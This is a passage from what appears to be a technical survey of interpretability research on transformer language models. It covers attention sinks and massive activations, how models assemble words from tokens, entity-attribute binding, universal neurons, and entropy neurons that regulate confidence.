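Normalization makes the size of massive activations puzzling. Once a few channels dominate a vector, raising them from 1,000 to 10,000 hardly changes what the next block reads. Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how each part of the model should change to lower the loss. This information takes the form of gradients, which flow back through the same connections as the forward computation. For the value vector v_s of token s:

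gradient at v_s = Σ_{t ≥ s} a_ts · g_t

Here a_ts is the attention from token t to token s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. If thousands of later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients add up at the first token. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. In the six models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions.

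RMSNorm weakens gradients roughly in proportion to the length of the vector it normalizes, so a token with a thousand times the usual length passes back about a thousandth of the usual gradient. On this account, massive activations develop because they protect the rest of the model from the gradients that a sink collects.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients in another way. Their V-scale method multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C), which shrinks small vectors, such as those at sinks, along with their gradients. In a model with 300 million parameters, the gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the massive activations were much smaller. A control that changed only the gradients, not the forward computation, had a similar result. This is good causal evidence that gradients contribute to massive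 activations, although they ran the control only at this small scale and don't rule out other causes, such as the optimizer.

The model in the last row of Sun and colleagues' table is hard to reconcile with this account. It had far fewer sink heads than the standard model, but its largest activation was ten times as big. If sinks create the pressure that massive activations relieve, fewer sinks should have meant smaller activations. The comparison isn't decisive, because nobody measured the gradients in that model.

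*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, suggests that a model uses extreme values to rescale everything else. Normalization shrinks the ordinary channels when a few are very large, as in the example with 4,096 channels. When the team clipped the extreme values but kept normalization, performance got worse. Removing normalization also removed the extreme values, but it harmed performance and made training less stable. Sun and colleagues' DynamicTanh model did not have these problems, so they probably depend on what replaces the normalization.

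### What sinks do for the model

Most researchers think that sinks let a model switch heads off, and Sun and colleagues' gates provide the best evidence for this. A gate that responded to the current token's vector almost eliminated sinks. A gate with a fixed setting barely affected them, and one computed only from the token's identity still left 31.1% of heads with a sink. If sinks only turned certain heads down permanently, the fixed gate should have replaced them, so they seem to provide a switch that depends on context.

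Chen and colleagues cite a different proposal, by Federico Barbero and colleagues in 2025. Attention mixes information between positions, and in a deep model too much mixing could make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. Attention to the first token would limit the mixing. This proposal is compatible with the idea that heads attend to the first token to switch off, since an idle head mixes nothing. It adds a reason why the whole model would benefit from many idle heads.

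Sun and colleagues also argue that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby text. Apart from the sink, sink heads mostly attend to tokens close to the current one, and the sink can absorb attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. In their experiments, the share of heads with a sink stayed between 42% and 46% whether the longest training context was 256 or 4,096 tokens. The share dropped to 13% only when they stopped counting the loss on the first 1,024 positions. This shows that predicting tokens early in a text encourages sinks. It is less direct evidence about what sink heads do with nearby tokens, since changing which positions count could affect training in other ways.

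### Models without sinks

If a sink is a makeshift switch, a model with a proper switch shouldn't need one. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best multiplied each head's output y, channel by channel, by a gate computed from the current token's normalized vector x:

y′ = y ⊙ σ(x · W)

W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that such a gate can only shrink the output, by an amount that differs between tokens and channels.

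In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activations from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. A simpler version with one gate value per head added only 1.6 million parameters and did nearly as well. Gates also made training more stable. In one pair of runs with a high learning rate, training failed for the standard model but not for the gated one.

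Only part of the improvement came from removing the sink. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that could go no lower than 0.5, so it could never switch a head off. The first token still received 45.1% of attention, but perplexity fell to 5.90, nearly half of the full improvement. They attribute this part to the non-linearity that a gate adds between two linear steps. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, gates removed the sinks without noticeably changing perplexity. So sinks seem to do little harm to a standard model's performance on ordinary text.

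Attention sinks may do more harm when developers extend a model to longer texts than it trained on. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.8 and their standard model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on. After an adjustment that extended both to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the standard model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt badly to the adjustment, but they offer no rigorous explanation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from much smaller models and much shorter contexts than those of current systems. The released Qwen3.5 models nevertheless use gates in the quarter of their layers that have full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

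### What sinks explain about behaviour

Knowledge of sinks has been useful mainly in engineering. To save memory, developers often store a model's activations as 8-bit numbers, which have about 256 possible values. If one fixed scale has to cover −3,818 to 3,818, the steps are about 30 apart and most ordinary activations round to zero. When Chen and colleagues used such a scale, their standard model lost almost all its ability to retrieve facts from a 2,048-token text, while the V-scale model kept much of its ability. They also cite earlier work that found a model stays stable on texts longer than its training context if the system keeps the sink tokens in memory.

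Knowing about attention sinks makes attention patterns easier to interpret, because a head with 95% of its attention on the first token is probably idle. It helps much less in explaining why the model gave a particular answer, because the sink vector is nearly the same in every prompt and so can carry almost no information about how prompts differ. In the IOI task, for example, knowing that a name mover head could attend to a sink doesn't explain why it attends to "Mary" instead, which depends on the signal from the S-inhibition heads.

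Ablation can make sinks look more informative than they are. Masking the first token nearly halved Qwen3 4B's benchmark average, so ranking parts by the damage their removal causes would put the sink near the top. But the damage mostly shows that other parts had come to depend on the sink, since models with gates perform as well or better with almost no sinks. The circuits for six different tasks share a core that includes a sink head. Sinks do help explain one strange behaviour, in which some models break down when a prompt repeats the same token many times.

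## Building words from tokens and binding attributes to entities

Detokenization and binding are general operations that, unlike attention sinks, work directly on what a text means, and nearly every text requires both. Detokenization combines the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word. Binding tracks which facts belong to which person or thing, for example that Ann has the key and Bob has the map.

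### Recovering whole words

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can't represent the whole word until it reaches "astern".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for signs of the word at this last token in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They built a probe, a simple classifier of the model's activations, to tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. On the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%. If the probe had merely detected pieces that often occur together, it should have done nearly as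 well there.

This shows that the model distinguishes words from nonwords. To test whether it also identifies the specific word, Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have their own token, such as "cats", and artificially split them into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". They checked which entry in the model's vocabulary was closest to the residual stream at the last piece. Around layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. When a typo had caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

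Words without their own token need a different test because they have no vocabulary entry to be compared with. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector from a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt, where the model had to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, no layer's vector worked. The model may not represent these as single words, or it may do so in a form that this prompt can't bring out.

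These vectors are good enough to use as new tokens. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted them with light training and added them to the vocabulary, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% before. Across three datasets, the number of tokens the model processed fell by 10.5% to 14.5%.

### The attention step and the MLP step

In Llama 2 7B, the last piece of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, then mostly stops attending to it. A little later, the outputs of some MLPs begin to resemble the whole word, a few layers before the residual stream does. When Kaplan and colleagues removed only those outputs, which come from about 5% of the layers for any given word, their success rate at recovering the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little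 effect on that rate. On a test of naming the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two, the model normally got 88% right, compared with 74% after random removals and 41% after the targeted ones.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that attention gathers the pieces of a word and the MLPs then look up the word in an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more cleanly by comparing pairs of split words, where the model successfully built one word and failed to build the other. They measured success by how closely the vector at the word's last piece, near the end of the model, matched the vector for the same word as a single token.

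In one set of word pairs, the words share their last token, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The MLP at "or" starts from the same token in both, so any difference must come through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output from "poor" into the run on "error" moved the final vector towards "poor", closing 53% of the gap to a successful "poor". In the other set, the words share their first token, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

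Three heads account for most of the attention effect. Their output points only slightly towards the finished word, with a cosine similarity of 0.05, so the word forms later. The effect is largely specific to split words. Copying the attention output between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

Busigin and Pinter dispute the idea of a lookup. When they scaled the MLP's output up from zero to its normal strength, the match improved smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because a vector from a lookup table would also strengthen gradually if scaled the same way.

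The two papers also disagree about depth. Busigin and Pinter found that removing any single MLP after the first four layers hardly mattered, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that the MLPs began contributing at around layers 3 or 4. The difference may come partly from self-repair, since other layers can compensate when a single MLP is removed, while Kaplan and colleagues simultaneously removed all the outputs that resembled the word. They also counted a word as recovered only when its vector resembled a vocabulary entry, which could happen well after the residual stream holds enough information to identify the word.

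Longer words need only a few more layers. Busigin and Pinter could close 80% of the gap by the third layer for two-piece words and by the seventh for six-piece words, partly because the middle pieces relay information from the first. They found the same division of labour in 12 models from eight families. Models needed one to five layers if they give attention heads direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten if they learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

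Some splits fail, including ones a person would expect to work. Llama 2 7B handles "ad" + "vanced" almost as if "advanced" were a single token. But after "advance" + "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word like "draft" or "diet". A probe on the third layer ranks a successful split above a failed one about 94% of the time, so researchers can often detect the failure long before the model produces output. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens, so they don't know whether the same two steps build rare words and technical terms, where detokenization probably matters most.

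### Token erasure and the stages of inference

Building a word also changes how the model stores its pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the residual stream of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy on the preceding tokens, and even on the current one, fell rapidly within the early layers. The same happened with names such as "Star Wars", which suggests models treat a familiar name much like a long word.

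The term "erasure" is a little misleading. In the repetition test, Llama 2 7B wrote out every piece of a word from a single vector taken at layers 5 to 7, so the vector still held the information in some form. The information had probably become part of the word's representation, where a probe trained on ordinary tokens couldn't detect it.

Erasure is clear on average, but it is a poor way to detect individual words. Feucht and colleagues tried to use it to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, their method extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were split words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names, though some others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists".

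Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that language models work in four stages, starting with detokenization. The model then builds features from the context, turns them into candidate next tokens, and finally removes the weaker candidates. They arrived at this hypothesis by deleting layers, or swapping neighbouring ones, in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. Changing most middle layers did little harm, but changing the first layer was catastrophic.

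That result is weaker evidence of detokenization than it might seem. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token and can't combine it with others. Lad and colleagues themselves regard the first layer as an extension of the token embedding. Their better evidence is that heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do, as we would expect if the early heads were assembling words. Lad and colleagues also warn that the stages overlap and describe averages, so an individual token may be processed differently.

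### Binding IDs

Once a model has represented "Ann", "key", "Bob" and "map", it still has to know which goes with which. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it adds a tag, called a binding ID, to each of them. After "Ann has the key. Bob has the map.", the residual stream would contain:

- at "Ann": f(Ann) + b_E(1)
- at "key": f(key) + b_A(1)
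- at "Bob": f(Bob) + b_E(2)
- at "map": f(map) + b_A(2)

Here f represents the content, b_E(k) is the tag for the k-th entity and b_A(k) is the tag for the k-th attribute. To answer "What does Bob have?", the model finds the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, researchers should be able to make the model treat the map as Ann's without changing any words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two attribute tags, b_A(2) − b_A(1), by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference at "key" and subtracting it at "map" swaps their tags. The same method can swap the people's tags. They tested it on LLaMA 30B with sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and asked which city each person lived in. The table illustrates their interventions with Ann and Bob, but the accuracies are from the capitals task, scored against the original text.

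| Intervention | Tags on Ann, Bob | Tags on key, map | Predicted answer for Ann | Accuracy, first person / second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | key | 99% / 100% |
| Swap attribute tags | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | map | 0% / 3% |
| Swap entity tags | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | map | 0% / 1% |
| Swap both | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | key | 97% / 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | key | 97–98% / 100% |

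The double swap is the most convincing result because it restored the original answers. If the single swaps had only disrupted the model's processing, doing both should have disrupted it more.

The tags also seem to be independent of where words appear in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encodings so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed. So a tag can mark the second pair wherever that pair begins in the text.

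Tags from one task also work in another. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a capitals prompt about three people with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from sentences about who likes which fruit, and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. With no tags or random ones, it was about 30%, roughly chance. Tags from sentences that list all the people first and all the countries afterwards gave 87%, so the model isn't just linking words that appear close together. This is good evidence for the second premise of the leverage argument, that a part does the same job wherever it works.

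Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception to binding IDs, which they call direct binding. When a prompt lists the options "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" before a film review, the model has to bind each letter to its option. In the 13-billion-parameter model they tested, the representation at the end of each option already contained its letter. Copying activations from one prompt to another at only the last part of each option, where the two prompts had identical text, almost completely changed which letter the model gave. If the model had used binding IDs, this should have made no difference.

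### Looking back for an answer

The binding-ID experiments show that tags control the answer, but they don't show how the model uses the tags to find it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process through the layers of Llama 3 70B in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds.

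They describe a repeated pattern called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside some content that the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token that will need the content. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. A question about the second character's drink takes two lookbacks:

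1. In layers 20 to 34, the characters and containers carry tags that record whether they came first or second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink holds copies of the tags of its character and container, along with its own tag.
3. The question supplies pointers to the right character and container. The final token uses them to retrieve the tag "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final token holds this tag but not the drink itself. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses the tag to fetch "coffee".

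A patching experiment supports the last step. The original story might mention beer first and coffee second, with "coffee" as the answer. Another story reverses the order and uses new drinks, so its answer, "tea", comes first. Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's vector from the other story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is what a pointer to the first drink should retrieve.

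Sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" seem to require a third lookback. Prakash and colleagues replaced activations with those from a story in which one character could see the other. In layers 24 to 31, replacing them only at this sentence or only at the question and answer had no effect. Replacing them in both places changed the answer, as expected if an address and a pointer have to match. The experiments couldn't establish exactly what the payload is, but the results are consistent with it being a tag for the observed character.

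Lookbacks match and copy, as induction heads do, but Prakash and colleagues consider the two fundamentally different because a lookback needs two copies of the same reference and induction needs only one. The main limitation of their study is that each experiment used just 80 simple stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each story had only two characters, so every item was either first or last.

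### What happens with long lists

A tag that records order works best for the first and last items in a list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on longer lists and found two signals besides the order tag.

In their method, one prompt gives Ann the key, Bob the map, Cara the coin and Dan the lamp, and asks what Dan has. A second prompt gives Bob the key, Ann the coin, Cara the map and Dan the lamp, and asks what Ann has. The researcher copies the final token's vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. Each possible signal then leads to a different answer.

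| Signal | What the copied vector points to | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | map |
| Lexical | the pair that contains "Ann" | key |
| Reflexive | the item "coin" itself | coin |

The reflexive signal could be the answer "coin", already retrieved, rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an answer that didn't appear in the first prompt. At this layer, the model didn't output that answer, so the vector must have held a pointer to something missing from that prompt. The model did output the answer one layer later.

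With 20 groups of items, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many other answers came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise there, and their relative importance depended on the question. In "Ann has the key", the token "key" can hold information about "Ann", so the model can answer "What does Ann have?" with the lexical signal, by looking for a token marked with "Ann". Because "key" comes after "Ann", the token "Ann" can't hold information about it, so "Who has the key?" relies more on the reflexive signal, which is a direct pointer.

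To predict the model's answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added the signals together. The score for group i is:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve that is widest for groups in the middle of the list. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights are fitted to data. On a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions, the combined formula scored 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B. A purely positional account, which puts all the probability on one group, scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly across groups.

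The comparison makes position look less useful than it is. With the bell curve but without the other two signals, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the poor result came from assuming that the positional signal was exact. The 0.95 was measured on probabilities averaged over 150 interventions per combination of signals, so individual answers may be harder to predict. The interventions also forced the three signals to disagree, whereas in an ordinary prompt they all lead to the same answer.

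When Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the text by putting filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

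Given these results, the earlier experiments with two pairs don't show that binding is a single mechanism. With two pairs, order alone is enough, and swapping the tags reverses the answer even though "key" may still hold some information about "Ann". The same test on the tenth of 20 pairs would probably give a much messier result. Models use several signals for binding, and the ones that matter depend on the length of the list, the place in it and the question. Researchers have even found different circuits for variants of one entity-binding task.

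This affects how researchers should interpret errors. A model that has lost the list might name an item that was never in it, while a model that has kept the items but lost the pairings would name one that belongs to a different entity. *Legible Failures* (2026) accounts for this in its tests. A model reads eight nouns, each paired with an action, then 64 random tokens, and then has to name the action for one noun. Random guessing among the 25 possible actions would be right 4% of the time, but the paper uses a stricter baseline of 12.5%, the expected score for a model that retained all eight actions but none of the pairings.

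## Neurons that recur across models and neurons that set confidence

Detokenization and binding are general because they work on almost any text. A mechanism can also be general because separately trained models all develop it. Olah and colleagues proposed that this is common. If so, one way to choose what to study is to look for what recurs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tried this with individual MLP neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Most neurons had no close counterpart in other models. The paper also described an unusual kind of neuron that adjusts how confident a model is.

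### The search for universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose responses correlated best with its own.

A high correlation might only mean that two layers hold similar information, however that information is spread over their neurons. As a baseline, the researchers therefore replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them and searched again. If individual neurons are nothing special, the mixtures should match equally well. The score for neuron i is its excess correlation:

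excess_i = average over the other models of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_k ρ(i, k)]

Here ρ is the correlation, j indexes the other model's neurons and k indexes the random mixtures. A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 scores 0.6. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5, although they acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

Only about 1.3% of neurons counted as universal in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) and in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. The researchers suggested that larger models might have proportionally fewer universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is closer in size to GPT-2 Small than to GPT-2 Medium.

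Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.2%, because Nandan and colleagues compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, though most neurons don't recur under any of these definitions.

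Nandan and colleagues also report that removing the universal neurons substantially changed the model's predictions, while removing all the others barely changed them. The second result is hard to believe, because the others make up about 95% of the model's MLP neurons. The paper describes this control only briefly, so the comparison is weak evidence that universal neurons matter more.

### What the universal neurons respond to

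Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly, as we would expect if each detects one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests to sort many of them into families.

The most common family of universal neurons responds to a single word or part of a word, and sits mostly in the first two layers. Some of these neurons respond to a letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other families respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to topics such as medicine. In later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the logits of related tokens, such as years.

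A few neurons control attention sinks. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes one head in layer 5 attend more to the first token, which reduces the size of the vector the head writes. This supports the idea that attention sinks serve to turn heads off.

Many of these families detect things that are easy to see in the text. Knowing that a neuron responds to commas is useful in any model that has one, but it doesn't explain much about the model's answers.

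### How an entropy neuron changes confidence

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron with large weights should be doing something useful. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on any logit. They called it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so high entropy means low confidence.

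The explanation depends on how the model normalizes the final residual stream vector just before the unembedding. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

1. The entropy neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. Almost all of this vector lies in directions that the unembedding ignores. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any of them. Researchers call these directions the effective null space.
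3. The added vector increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number.
4. The part of the residual stream that determines the logits therefore shrinks, and all the logits shrink by the same factor.

In symbols, let x be the final vector without the neuron's contribution and σ its standard deviation. If the neuron adds a vector with standard deviation s, at right angles to x and inside the null space, then:

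logits ≈ W_U · x / √(σ² + s²)

W_U is the unembedding matrix. With σ = 1 and s = √3, the divisor rises from 1 to 2, which halves every logit. This might look as follows for a model choosing between three tokens.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| coffee | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| water | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

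The tokens stay in the same order, but the model is less confident. The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if the next token is "tea", but falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if it is "water". Lower confidence increases the loss a little when the model's top prediction is right and can reduce it a lot when that prediction is wrong.

To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron's activation higher than usual. The LayerNorm divisor and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer wrote in nearly the opposite direction and lowered the entropy. However, setting a neuron's activation artificially shows what it can do, not how the model uses it on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation reduced entropy, so the researchers thought the full mechanism might be more complicated.

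### Separating the effect of normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how much of the effect comes through normalization. They ablated a neuron by fixing it at its average value, then calculated the change in loss in two ways. For the total effect, they let the final normalization recompute its divisor. For the direct effect, they kept the divisor at its original value. The share that comes through normalization is then:

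1 − (direct effect / total effect)

If ablation changes the loss by 0.10 when the divisor can change and by 0.02 when it is held fixed, roughly 80% of the effect passes through the divisor. This is only an estimate, because both effects are averages of absolute changes and the effect through the divisor can partly cancel the direct effect.

Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. Entropy neurons exist in several model families. About 80% of their effect came through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect comes through another route.

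Stolfo and colleagues also identified token-frequency neurons. When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in text overall. Token-frequency neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from this distribution by changing each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

new logit = old logit + c · (log f_t − average log f)

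Here f_t is the frequency of token t, and c depends on how active the neuron is. If one token is 100 times as common as another and c = 0.5, the ratio of their probabilities becomes 10 times as large. Unlike a uniform rescaling, this can change which token is most probable.

One token-frequency neuron in Pythia 410M makes common tokens less likely. This brings predictions closer to the frequency distribution because the model on average overpredicts common tokens. Token-frequency neurons had effects comparable to those of entropy neurons in the Pythia models, and smaller effects in GPT-2 Small.

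### Hedging when text repeats

Induction heads can make a model very confident, and sometimes wrong, because a repeated phrase may continue differently the second time, as when "Mr. Smith" is followed later by "Mr. Jones". Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once, and tracked the activations of six entropy neurons. Four changed substantially during the repetition.

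The researchers then stopped individual neurons from rising above their average activation during the first copy. For one neuron, this lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction in entropy was at most 20%. Two of the other entropy neurons had slightly increased the model's confidence.

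Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads activate the hedging neuron by making the strongest induction head attend only to the first token, which effectively turned it off. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average on repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. This average contains no information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to whether the text is repeating.

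That signal isn't enough by itself. Adding the same average output during the first copy hardly activated the neuron. Induction heads also seem to act on most of the entropy neurons, including this one, through later components. The researchers did not fully trace these components, so they only partly explained the connection between the two general mechanisms.

### Later tests

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this mechanism by removing normalization from the GPT-2 models. They replaced each LayerNorm with a version that divides by a constant, fine-tuning the models during the process. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working when the divisor is fixed.

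Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version's entropy also fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and it became overconfident. This is good causal evidence, but ordinary fine-tuning with LayerNorm left in place also weakened the neurons considerably, though it did not disable them. Baroni and colleagues think disabling these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. Other mechanisms, such as copy suppression, also affect calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

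The model without LayerNorm predicted held-out web text almost as well as the fine-tuned control, with a loss of 2.764 compared with 2.739. Either confidence control through normalization lowers average loss only slightly, or other parts of the model can largely replace it after some retraining.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, a newer model, the neurons that wrote most heavily into the null space had smaller weights than other neurons, so the search could no longer rely on large weights.

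Tighidet and colleagues then gave models false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt, the model's knowledge or neither. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average changed the source of the answer in at most 1% of cases. In Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, that was more often than for nearly all random groups of the same number of neurons.

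They concluded that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt, but the evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, ablating these neurons turned 6.2% of the answers that had come from neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge into copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But answers from the model's own knowledge became copies slightly less often than with random neurons. The results also depended heavily on the ablation value. Fixing the same neurons at a very high value changed the source of 99.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers.

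The models always gave their most probable token, and rescaling all the logits equally could not have changed which token that was. Even the small changes therefore imply that some of these neurons affect which answer the model chooses as well as its confidence. This fits the finding that normalization accounts for only part of their effect.

### Transfer and explanation

Findings about neurons that recur across models can transfer from one model to another. Once researchers understood entropy neurons in GPT-2, they knew roughly where to look for them in Llama 2. But this approach is limited because few neurons are universal. At the 0.5 threshold, choosing targets by recurrence would leave out at least 94% of neurons in every model that Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues studied.

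Models may still have much in common, because two models may represent the same thing using different combinations of neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Michael Lan and colleagues, who compared learned features instead and found considerable similarity between models. Gurnee and colleagues took their own result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

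Entropy neurons recur across models more reliably than most neurons, but they explain only a narrow aspect of behaviour. In the three-token example, halving the logits lowers the top token's probability in the same way whether that token is "tea" or "water". A complete account of the neuron would explain why the probability of "tea" was 66.5% instead of 86.7%, but not why "tea" had the highest logit. To explain that, a researcher would have to find the heads and MLPs that raised the logit.

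*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. That may be too strong, because the paper compared the neurons' weights, and post-training could change how strongly the same neurons respond. Entropy neurons are evidence about how a model calibrates its token probabilities, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes from how it works out how sure to sound when a user asks.

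Entropy neurons matter to anyone tracing a circuit because a common shortcut for estimating a component's effect on a logit treats the normalization divisor as fixed, which hides most of what these neurons do in GPT-2. When Baroni and colleagues checked this shortcut on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, its average error was about half the size of the true effect.

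## General mechanisms found by studying narrow tasks: copy suppression and successor heads

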